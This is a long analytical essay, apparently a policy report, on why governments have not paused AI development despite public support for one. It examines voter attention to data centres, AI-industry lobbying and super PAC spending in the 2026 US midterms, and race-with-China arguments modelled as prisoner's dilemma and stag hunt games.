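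All four probably describe the same question. The Associated Press, NBC and CBS were among the sponsors of one survey of more than 100,000 voters by the firm SSRS, and the percentages match. The most likely wording is "AI data centers", since a reporter could shorten it to either "AI" or "data centers". If so, the 56% figure is about the buildings that house AI and does not show that most voters had AI development in mind, let alone a pause.

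The figure also has a weakness common to all ratings, since people could call several factors crucial. About half called high prices crucial, and slightly more than half said the same of government corruption. About nine in ten called the cost of living a crucial or major factor.

NDTV Profit (2026) reported that two-thirds of voters in the same exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. The Associated Press put the share at about six in ten. In March, 57% of registered voters had told NBC that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, so opinion may have soured over the year, though the two polls asked different questions of different groups. These questions measure what people think of AI, not how much weight they give it. Far fewer voters called AI crucial, so many of those who expected harm must have voted mainly on something else.

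Data centres nevertheless seem to have become an issue that could lose politicians votes. In Pew's October survey, 61% of voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centres nearby, and only 8% liked them for it. Even among voters who backed Republicans, those who disliked such leaders outnumbered those who liked them by about three to one. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for data centres. He still lost his election to a Democrat who told voters that the halt was in name only.

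The salience view predicts reversals like Abbott's. He had strong reasons to side with the industry, but when people began to care, he changed his position, or at least claimed to. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, described the same mechanism after the election, when he predicted that members of Congress would fear angry voters more than the industry's campaign money, according to NDTV Profit. Jacquez works for a progressive group that would like this to be true.

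### What voters were worried about

People can oppose a data centre without having any view on superintelligence. In August 2026, survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults about data centres and had them explain any opposition in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 28% mentioned harm to the environment, 15% their quality of life, and 10% utility bills. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry in general. Some of that group may fear losing control of AI, but far more people were worried about water, noise and electricity.

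The same researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. This does not establish that data centres changed anyone's vote. People who had already turned against President Trump may have turned against data centres because he praised them.

Jobs are another large part of the worry. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers feared technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. When Fox News asked voters in April about AI's effects in six areas, they were most negative about privacy, which 63% thought AI hurt, and job creation, which 56% thought it hurt. The share of people who told Pew that unemployment was a very big national problem rose from 25% in February 2025 to 36% in April 2026, although they may not have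 been thinking of AI.

Fear of catastrophe does not seem to have grown in the same way. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of people who believed AI poses a risk to humankind hardly changed between August 2025 and October 2026. AI became a campaign issue over roughly that period, but a rise in the number of people who fear extinction is unlikely to be the reason. People who already believed in the risk may have come to care more about it, which a question about belief would not measure.

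Data centres may also stand for several worries at once. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said after the election that they represented fear of losing jobs to AI, rising energy prices and the power of technology companies. In CBS's exit poll, voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who expected it to help were more open to one. A few winning candidates did talk about the larger danger from AI. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia used his victory speech to attack technology executives who build bunkers while warning of human extinction, but he tied the danger to resentment of the rich, which was already winning votes.

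### Whether more attention would bring a pause

Campaigners who want stronger AI laws usually try to make voters care more about AI. Anton Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that this could backfire. AI affects people through complicated systems, so once it becomes a big political issue, voters will blame it for unemployment or cultural change whether or not it is responsible. Politicians will attach it to fights they are already having, as he thinks Bernie Sanders did when his long campaign against corporate power led him to support a pause. Support for AI laws will then rise and fall with the economy and those politicians' popularity, regardless of the actual danger.

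Leicht thinks this matters most for frontier safety, where a badly designed law may be worse than none. Heavy-handed rules could lead companies to keep their most capable systems in-house, where the public would have less control over them. He expects a popular movement for a pause to fail, and thinks specialists from industry and AI safety would do better to compromise while the public is paying little attention.

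Leicht accepts that public attention is good at stopping things. Musicians in Nashville and people who fear extinction could jointly oppose a federal ban on state AI laws without agreeing on what those laws should say. A town can also refuse a data centre by itself, but a national pause needs a new law that passes both houses of Congress and survives a presidential veto. Even if its supporters shared an anger at technology companies, they would still have to agree on which systems the pause covers and when it ends.

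Critics of Leicht can reply that industry usually wins through quiet bargaining. In Culpepper's account, managers got their way on takeovers because the public wasn't paying attention, and AI companies have a similar advantage in expertise. The US federal record so far supports the critics, since voters have rarely ranked AI first and the federal government has settled for a voluntary accord instead of binding standards. But states such as Colorado and California have passed their own AI laws, and Europe's record also fits Leicht's view better. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and a year later AI still ranked low among public concerns in France, Germany and Poland. When voters pay little attention to an issue, officials and organised interests decide it, and in the EU they chose to regulate.

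Leicht answers the charge of favouring industry by pointing out that the safety side is well funded and has good access to policymakers, unlike the small groups that once fought tobacco companies. He also thinks companies should compromise early, because if they refuse, their opponents will turn to populists who will write harsher laws. But this threat works only if companies believe the public could turn on them. Private bargaining may therefore depend on someone else campaigning publicly, and November's results probably did more to make the threat believable than any private meeting.

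The new Congress will be a good test of how much voters' interest in AI matters. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their voters care more about the issue. In Pew's October survey, AI was very important to 54% of voters who backed Democratic candidates and 34% of those who backed Republicans. If lack of interest was the main obstacle to binding AI rules, the new majorities should pass at least some, even if Trump vetoes them. If the bills stay in committee, the main obstacle is probably something else.

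## The view that industry money blocks action

AI companies have far more to lose from a pause than any one voter has to gain, so they have more reason to pay for influence over the decision. On this view, the companies can outspend everyone who wants governments to act, however popular a pause is. A pause needs a new law, so they only have to block it at one point, such as a committee or the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes. They can do that without changing the public's mind or winning over most of Congress.

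A company can pay lobbyists to argue against a bill, or buy advertising to help friendly candidates and hurt hostile ones. It can also let politicians know it is ready to spend, which may stop them from proposing a bill at all. Lobbying and campaign spending leave public records, but a successful threat may leave none, so the recorded sums could understate the industry's influence.

### Lobbying in Washington

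OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) lists the amounts in their filings as $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, a total of $5.79 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts the total at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods, since Nvidia uses a definition in tax law and the other two use the one in the lobbying law.

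Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, while OpenAI first passed $1 million this year (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*).

These sums are small compared with what is at stake. Nvidia spent $6.04 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, about a millionth of its market value of nearly $6 trillion. If lobbying could reliably decide whether a company can keep selling its main product, companies would presumably spend much more on it. But they may also spend little because they think a pause is too unlikely to be worth fighting.

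The reported subjects of this lobbying fit that second explanation. Anthropic listed children's online safety, export controls and who pays for data centres' electricity. OpenAI discussed cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, safety oversight, and protection from antitrust law for companies that share information. Nvidia's subjects included export controls and 6G networks. A pause is not among these subjects, and the companies do not all want the same thing. POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight, although Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told it that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

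### The veto of California's safety bill

The 2024 fight over California's Senate Bill 1047 is a better test of lobbying, because large companies campaigned against a safety bill and got the result they wanted. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to give the state attorney general their safety plans and be able to shut down models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm. The bill would not have imposed a pause, since developers could have kept training models.

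The bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, told Pluribus News that the industry's campaign was out of proportion to its public support, since polls showed broad approval of AI safety rules. He was talking about such rules in general, not this bill.

OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which gives the supporters' account. Anthropic became more favorable after lawmakers amended the bill, though its letter to Newsom said only that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs. Opponents argued that the testing requirements would cripple start-ups and damage the state's economy, even though the bill covered only very expensive models (The Markup's *Why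 Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024)).

*Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary* claims that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made those arguments first, that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li repeated them, and that members of Congress then did the same, ending with Nancy Pelosi. Andreessen Horowitz was a lead investor in Li's company. This suggests that money helped spread the arguments, but people who already dislike a bill also borrow each other's arguments without being paid to.

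Google's filing does not show how much it spent against SB 1047, because it does not divide the total by bill. The company spent $10.7 million on influencing California's government between July and September 2024, the quarter in which the bill was vetoed. This was nearly 90 times as much as a year before, but CalMatters (2024) found that $9.75 million of it went to two organisations that ran advertisements against bills to make technology companies pay for news. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, said that Google's work against it in the Capitol "was not a tidal wave of activity" and took place more online.

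In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power instead of by how people used them. He argued that it could therefore give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. His stated reasons had little to do with leaving the industry alone, and he wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

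Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* concludes that Newsom "buckled under industry pressure". That reading gets some support from his decision in 2025 to sign Wiener's narrower Senate Bill 53. Like the earlier bill, it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the size threshold was probably not a decisive objection. But Senate Bill 53 followed recommendations from independent experts, which may have reassured him.

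The pressure may not have involved much money either. Newsom begins his argument in the veto message by noting that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor can worry about losing them even if they hire no lobbyists. Eight Democratic members of Congress raised the same worry about the state's "innovation economy" in a letter to him, quoted by the AI Now Institute, which blames the veto on industry pressure. The case shows that determined opposition from large companies can help stop a bill that passed by large majorities, but it doesn't show that spending made their opposition effective.

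### The two election networks

Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It supports a single, light set of federal rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

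The network has a main super PAC and two affiliates that deal with candidates, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. A non-profit arm, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), one of the network's two leaders, Josh Vlasto, had been a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC.

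The pro-AI super PAC Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake, which spent nearly $200 million in 2024 helping supporters of cryptocurrency and attacking critics, including Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost his seat. Fairshake's advertisements mostly avoided cryptocurrency, and Leading the Future planned to do the same with AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). One of its first advertisements praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a Trump conservative and never mentioned AI directly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). This approach lets the industry gain allies in Congress without persuading voters that AI needs less regulation.

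The rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules and is led by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. By the summer of 2026, an organisation in the network, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, 2026). According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Anthropic prohibited the use of its gift on elections. That restriction may matter less than it seems, because money for other activities frees up unrestricted donations for elections. Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million.

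### What the spending totals count

Published totals for the 2026 elections differ by tens of millions of dollars because some count all of a network's political spending and others count only what it spent on particular races. Sledge counted spending on the primaries from federal records. Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026), an Arabic report on his investigation, gives the later figure for the general election. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* covers Leading the Future's involvement in the primaries, and Newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική* (2026) reports an October count by a watchdog group.

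| Source | What the figure counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit | Leading the Future's spending on the midterms | At least $54 million |
| NDTV Profit | Public First's spending on the midterms, by its own numbers | More than $63 million |
| Stan | All AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| Sledge | Both networks' spending on primaries | $50.7 million |
| Arab48 | Both networks' spending on the general election, up to late October | About $8.5 million |
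| UA.News | Leading the Future's spending on primaries | $27.38 million |
| Stan | Leading the Future's spending on the general election | About $10 million |
| Newmoney | Spending by Leading the Future's Democratic and Republican affiliates, as of October | About $34 million |

Leading the Future spent about $37 million of its $54 million on primary and general elections. The remaining $17 million or so includes more than $2 million for the Florida governor's race, which a count of congressional seats would leave out. Much of the rest may have gone to running costs and advertisements that did not name a candidate. Public First's total may also include money it passed to other groups, such as $3 million for a committee supporting Wiener's campaign for Congress. The $79 million figure is therefore a better measure of what AI groups spent on congressional races, while the totals of $54 million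 and $63 million, together about $117 million, better reflect the two networks' overall effort.

The most impressive figures are for money that Leading the Future never spent. It announced commitments of $140 million, but Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees. The AI totals also leave out most political spending by people with AI businesses. Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, far more than both networks combined. He had many reasons, but politicians who want to keep his support have reason to consider his companies too.

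### Why win rates don't show influence

Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation, backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported the result. Public First backed 17, and 10 won. Leading the Future's win rate was much higher, but it gave mostly to candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway.

A fair test compares the number of winners with the number we would expect if the money had no effect. That number is

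expected wins = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

where each p is one candidate's chance of winning without the network's help. Suppose 40 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates had a 95% chance and the other eight had a 40% chance. The expected number is 40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.4, or about 41. These chances are invented, but they show how a network could spend millions, elect 41 of 48 candidates and change no result at all.

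The super PACs' success rate also depends on whether one counts seats or dollars. White, in *Election results*, combines AI and cryptocurrency super PACs and finds that they got the result they wanted in 80 of the 88 seats where they spent on primaries. Yet 28% of the dollars went to the losing side. The groups won more reliably in races where they spent less, as we would expect if many of those races were never in doubt.

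Backing a certain winner can still be worthwhile, because the winner may listen to the donor later. Leading the Future spent nearly $600,000 on Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whose position on innovation is close to its own. But he may have held that view already, and other candidates it backed took positions less favourable to the group. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates it supported most, called for federal guardrails. Byron Donalds, the Republican it helped in Florida, supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

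### The New York and South Carolina races

Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores in the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Bores, a New York State Assembly member, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and he blamed AI "oligarchs" for his loss.

Yet by Stan's account, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, nearly twice what the opposing network spent against him. (Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million.) If money alone decided the race, Bores should have won. Attacks may have done more per dollar than praise, but Bores, who wrote an AI law, lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and did not oppose such laws.

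In South Carolina's general election, American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC close to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. NDTV Profit gives a lower figure of more than $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

This does not show that the money was useless, since Graham might have lost by more without it. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Building the Future entered the race in its final weeks, as the seat looked increasingly at risk. Groups that spend on candidates in trouble will often back losers, just as groups that spend on safe seats back winners. Democrats also won that night in many places where AI groups had spent little.

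The race does suggest that the industry's support has become a liability. In a Data for Progress survey of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three-quarters said they would be less inclined to support a candidate backed by AI super PACs, according to Arab48. People are poor judges of what would change their vote, so the true effect is surely smaller. But the networks seem to have taken the risk seriously. By late October, only about 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

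### The threat of spending

When a legislator sees $8 million of advertising against the author of an AI law, the easiest response is to work on something else. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, argued that Leading the Future meant to "intimidate" lawmakers in this way, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. One attack could then influence hundreds of politicians. If so, the $140 million the network announced would also have mattered more than the $54 million it spent, because politicians decide how to act before they know where the money will go.

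The claim that industry money keeps legislators from writing bills at all is the hardest version of the money view to disprove, because unwritten bills leave no record. But if money had this effect, it should have reduced the number of AI bills, and there is little sign that it did. Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 by October 2026, about half of them aimed at reducing harms, according to a count that POGO cites. Introducing a bill takes little courage, though, so a better measure would be how many members pushed one through a committee against the industry's wishes.

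By the autumn the threat had also become less believable. The attack on Bores mobilised AI safety campaigners and cost Leading the Future a second donation from Brockman. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Manny Rutinel and Wiener, who wrote important AI laws in Colorado and California, won seats in Congress with Public First's support. Sherrod Brown, whose earlier defeat had established Fairshake's reputation, won in Ohio after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres.

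A legislator who proposes safety rules can hope that Public First will counter Leading the Future's advertisements, but one who proposes a pause has less reason to expect that help, because Public First's largest known donor is an AI company that would have to stop work under a pause.

### What research on money in politics suggests

Political scientists have found much weaker links between spending and policy than most people assume. For their 2009 book *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues chose 98 issues by asking a sample of Washington lobbyists what they were working on, and followed each for up to four years. The side with more money was only slightly more likely to win. Policy did not change on most of the issues, so defenders of the existing policy usually won.

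One reason is that the two sides were often more evenly matched than their members' individual wealth would suggest, because large companies and popular causes joined the same coalitions. AI policy looks similar, since Anthropic is funding the push for stricter rules and OpenAI's president is funding the other side. Another reason is that wealthy groups may have shaped existing policy long before the period the researchers studied. Existing AI policy already favors the industry, because companies can train what they like and only their opponents need a new law.

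These findings do not fit well with the claim that the richer side simply buys the result. They fit better with Gilens and Page's finding that federal policy rarely changes, even when most people want it to. The same study also found that interest groups had substantial influence. But a group can have influence through its members, expertise or importance to the economy, and the estimate does not separate these from its spending.

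Money seems to buy access. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The organisation told a randomly chosen group of offices that these people were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they knew they would be meeting donors. Because the offices were chosen at random, this difference can't reflect donors being better informed or closer to the politician's views.

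The experiment did not test whether a meeting changes how anyone votes. Access probably matters most on technical subjects like AI, where politicians tend to defer to business expertise, as they did in Culpepper's takeover cases. Access is a more modest influence than the word "buy" suggests, but it may be enough to weaken a definition or delay a hearing.

### Blocking a pause and blocking weaker rules

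Most of the evidence for industry influence concerns rules much milder than a pause. SB 1047 would have required safety plans, and Leading the Future attacked Bores over a law that lets companies keep developing new models. Companies that fight measures like these would presumably fight a pause harder. They have not yet had to, because the Sanders–Casar bill has stayed in committee without any known campaign as large as the one against SB 1047.

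Neither Leading the Future nor Public First is known to support a pause. Leading the Future talks about winning the race with China, while Public First promotes stricter oversight, and Amodei has called stopping development undesirable. NDTV Profit describes both networks as "unabashed promoters of AI" that depend largely on money from technology. They disagree over how to regulate an industry that both expect to continue. Voters who want development to stop have no comparable network to support, and politicians hear less about that option than they might expect from its poll numbers.

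The timing of the spending weakens this view, however. YouGov found majority support for a six-month pause in April 2023, more than two years before Leading the Future existed and three years before OpenAI spent $1 million on lobbying in a single quarter. Google, Meta and Microsoft were already experienced lobbyists in 2023. But Congress had passed neither a pause nor binding safety standards before the recent surge in spending, so the surge can't explain that earlier inaction.

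Britain limits how much candidates and parties may spend on election campaigns, and it has nothing like the American super PACs. If election spending were the main obstacle to a pause, Britain should have found one easier to adopt, yet its government rejected even a ban on superintelligence. Companies can still lobby British ministers, and ministers can still want their investment, but neither form of influence depends on campaign spending.

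## The view that governments fear losing to China

Rivalry between countries could keep any government from pausing AI, whatever its election laws. The race argument is that a country that pauses alone will lose a decisive lead to a rival, in practice China. A leader who believes this can refuse a pause even while accepting that AI is dangerous and that voters want one.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay asking companies and governments to slow down. The next day, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins" (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026)). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, rejected a moratorium the same day because "China will overlap us". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had gone further that week, saying that "nothing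 else would matter" if China pulled away on AI and that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)).

The administration has taken the same position in its policy documents. In January 2025, Trump signed an executive order making it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. The White House titled its July 2025 action plan *Winning the Race* and compared the contest to the space race.

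But the argument is older than this administration. Soon after the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told the Australian Financial Review that a six-month pause would "simply benefit China". John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, objected that adversaries would not stop. Marc Andreessen, later one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* that the greatest risk of AI was that China would dominate it. Fear of China can help explain why the US government did nothing about a pause in 2023, before the AI super PACs existed.

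### Which game governments are playing

Whether the race argument works depends on what a country would gain by racing while its rival paused. Suppose two countries must each choose to pause or race. The table gives one country's payoffs, in invented units where higher is better.

| This state's choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if a sole lead is a great prize | 4 | 1 |
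| Race, if a sole lead carries a high risk of accident | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states pause, 1 if both race, and 0 if it pauses alone. Racing is then better whether the rival pauses (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). So both states race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each by pausing together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

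Now suppose that a state racing alone might lose control of what it builds, so that racing alone is worth only 2. A state that expects its rival to pause should then pause too, since 3 beats 2, but a state that expects its rival to race should still race. Let q be the chance that the rival pauses and r the value of racing alone. Pausing is worth 3q on average, and racing is worth rq + (1 − q). For any r below 4, pausing is better when

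q > 1 / (4 − r)

With r at 2, pausing is better if the chance that the rival also pauses is above one half. With r at 1, the chance only has to be above one third. With r at 3 or more, pausing is never better, even if the rival is certain to pause. When r is below 3, the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that people who make the race argument should see the race as a stag hunt, in which each country does best if both cooperate. They reason that if AI is powerful enough to give one country a decisive advantage, it is also powerful enough to escape its makers' control, or to frighten the rival into starting a war before the system is finished.

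Trump may not believe he is in either game. He says that the United States is ahead and will stay ahead, so he may prefer a race between the two countries to a pause by both. In that case no treaty to pause would attract him, even one that China was certain to keep. He also calls the danger a hoax, and someone who believes that has little reason to pause even without a rival.

The size of the American lead also matters, because a short pause need not use it all up. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. On that estimate, the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would use up most of the lead, and a two-year pause would use up all of it. But Chinese developers might slow down during a pause, because they would have no new American models to learn from.

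### Checking that a rival has stopped

A promise to pause is worth little if the other side can't check it. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to check large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, developers would keep records of the training, and inspectors would test whether the recorded training could have produced the snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock of chips.

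Inspections can create risks by revealing too much. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states often forgo agreements because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose military secrets. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled competing AI teams that could go faster by neglecting safety, and found that the danger grew as the teams learned more about each other's capabilities. Ideally, inspectors would confirm that training had stopped without revealing how far it had got.

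If inspectors catch cheating fast enough, a pause can be worthwhile even when racing alone is worth 4 a year. Over two years, a state that keeps the agreement gets 3 a year, for a total of 6. A state that cheats gets 4 in the first year, but if its rival notices and resumes racing, the cheating state gets only 1 in the second, for a total of 5. If the rival never notices, the cheating state gets 8.

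Bessent's remark that there would be "no day after tomorrow" implies that a country that fell behind could never catch up. If a one-year lead is permanent, discovering afterwards that a country cheated on a pause would be too late. People who agree that AI is dangerous can therefore still disagree about a pause if they have different views on how long a lead would last and how soon anyone would notice cheating.

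### What voters think about the race

Many Americans share their leaders' concern about China. In a September 2026 CBS News/YouGov poll, most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Yet 55% wanted companies to slow down or stop, so at least some people must want both. They may think the country can slow down and stay ahead, or hope that China will slow down too.

Trump's voters are divided on a pause. In the Politico poll, nearly half of those who voted for him in 2024 thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. But 44% of his voters supported a pause and 40% opposed one, according to Irtafax (2026), a Ukrainian account of the poll. The difference is too small to show which side is larger, but concern about the race has not turned most of them against a pause.

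When AP-NORC asked what the government's priorities on AI should be, slightly under half of adults called competing with China highly important. More adults gave that rating to each of human control, jobs, the environment, the economy and innovation. The Los Angeles Times reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate competition highly important. In the earlier Fox News poll, most voters also put being careful ahead of beating China.

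Politicians who refuse a pause because of China therefore give the race more weight than most voters do. The argument may still keep them from losing votes, because it gives people who would like a pause a patriotic reason to accept not having one.

### Selling chips to the rival

A government that expects catastrophe if China gets ahead should hesitate to sell China the chips used to train advanced models. But in December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the company's best, in return for a 25% payment to the US government.

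The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records in November 2026, on the day Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. Between December and May, the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 H200s and similar AMD chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The department approved 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies that allegedly have military backing.

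An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. If Tencent ran 150,000 of these chips at 40% of that speed, it would take about two days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill.

Few of the chips seem to have arrived, however. A Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them. Bessent attributed the lack of orders to China's efforts to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Commerce Department points to a January 2026 rule that added security requirements. The same rule replaced the department's presumption of refusing such licences with case-by-case review.

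Supporters of the sales see them as a way to win the race. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in 2025 that China's developers would come to depend on American technology if they could buy chips that were good but not the best. The sales could also slow the growth of Chinese chip makers. But it is hard to argue that the American lead would survive these sales but not a six-month pause, unless the sales would shrink the lead much less than the pause would.

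On 16 November the administration moved to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Companies headquartered outside the United States now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. But when reporters asked Trump that day how hard to press China, he said he did not want to "insult" the country just before visiting it. The same week he suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Fear of China affects his chip policy, but so do diplomacy and trade.

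Congress has acted more as the race argument would predict. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to advance a bill that would require licences to export some advanced chips and prohibit sales of the most powerful ones to countries of concern. David Sacks, then Trump's special adviser on AI, opposed it (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). Members of both parties were willing to restrict American companies to keep China from benefiting, so many of them may sincerely oppose a pause for the same reason.

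Sacks's own response is harder to reconcile with this view. When Amodei and Altman called for slower development in September, he told them to "go ahead" and said they needed nobody's permission. If he believed that a slowdown would hand China a decisive lead, he should have urged them not to slow down. But he may simply have doubted that they meant it, since he also accused them of worrying about lawsuits.

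### Officials who accept the danger

The race argument works best at explaining officials who think AI is dangerous but refuse to limit it unilaterally. Johnson wants "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", but does not want the country to "lose our edge", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Bessent has negotiated with China over shared risks while insisting that American laboratories keep their lead, which he calls the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

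Even supporters of slower development worry about acting alone. Amodei wants democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with "authoritarian powers" such as China, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Burnham also wants an international agreement and has not proposed that Britain pause first.

Still, China is a convenient reason to give, because an official who fears losing donors or investment can cite it without mentioning either. The argument is also stronger against a long pause than against lighter rules. A few weeks of mandatory testing would use up little of a seven-month lead, yet Johnson warned that the country would "lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to regulate AI at all.

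### Countries with no lead to lose

Canada, Germany and Spain have not paused AI either, though close to half of the people polled there for Politico supported a pause. None of the three has a lead over China to protect, so their inaction seems to be evidence against the race argument. It is weak evidence, because a pause in a country with few frontier developers would do little to reduce the danger. Its leaders could oppose a pause simply because it would have drawbacks and almost no benefit for them.

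Governments can also fear falling behind countries other than China. In September von der Leyen paired her call for pacing with plans for talks with the leading laboratories and international work on testing and early warning. By the end of November she was urging Europe to speed up. Europe trails both the United States and China, so she could worry about its position even if China stopped. The race argument fits Europe better if it means that no country wants to stop while any other continues than if it is about China alone.

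### What the US–China talks have produced

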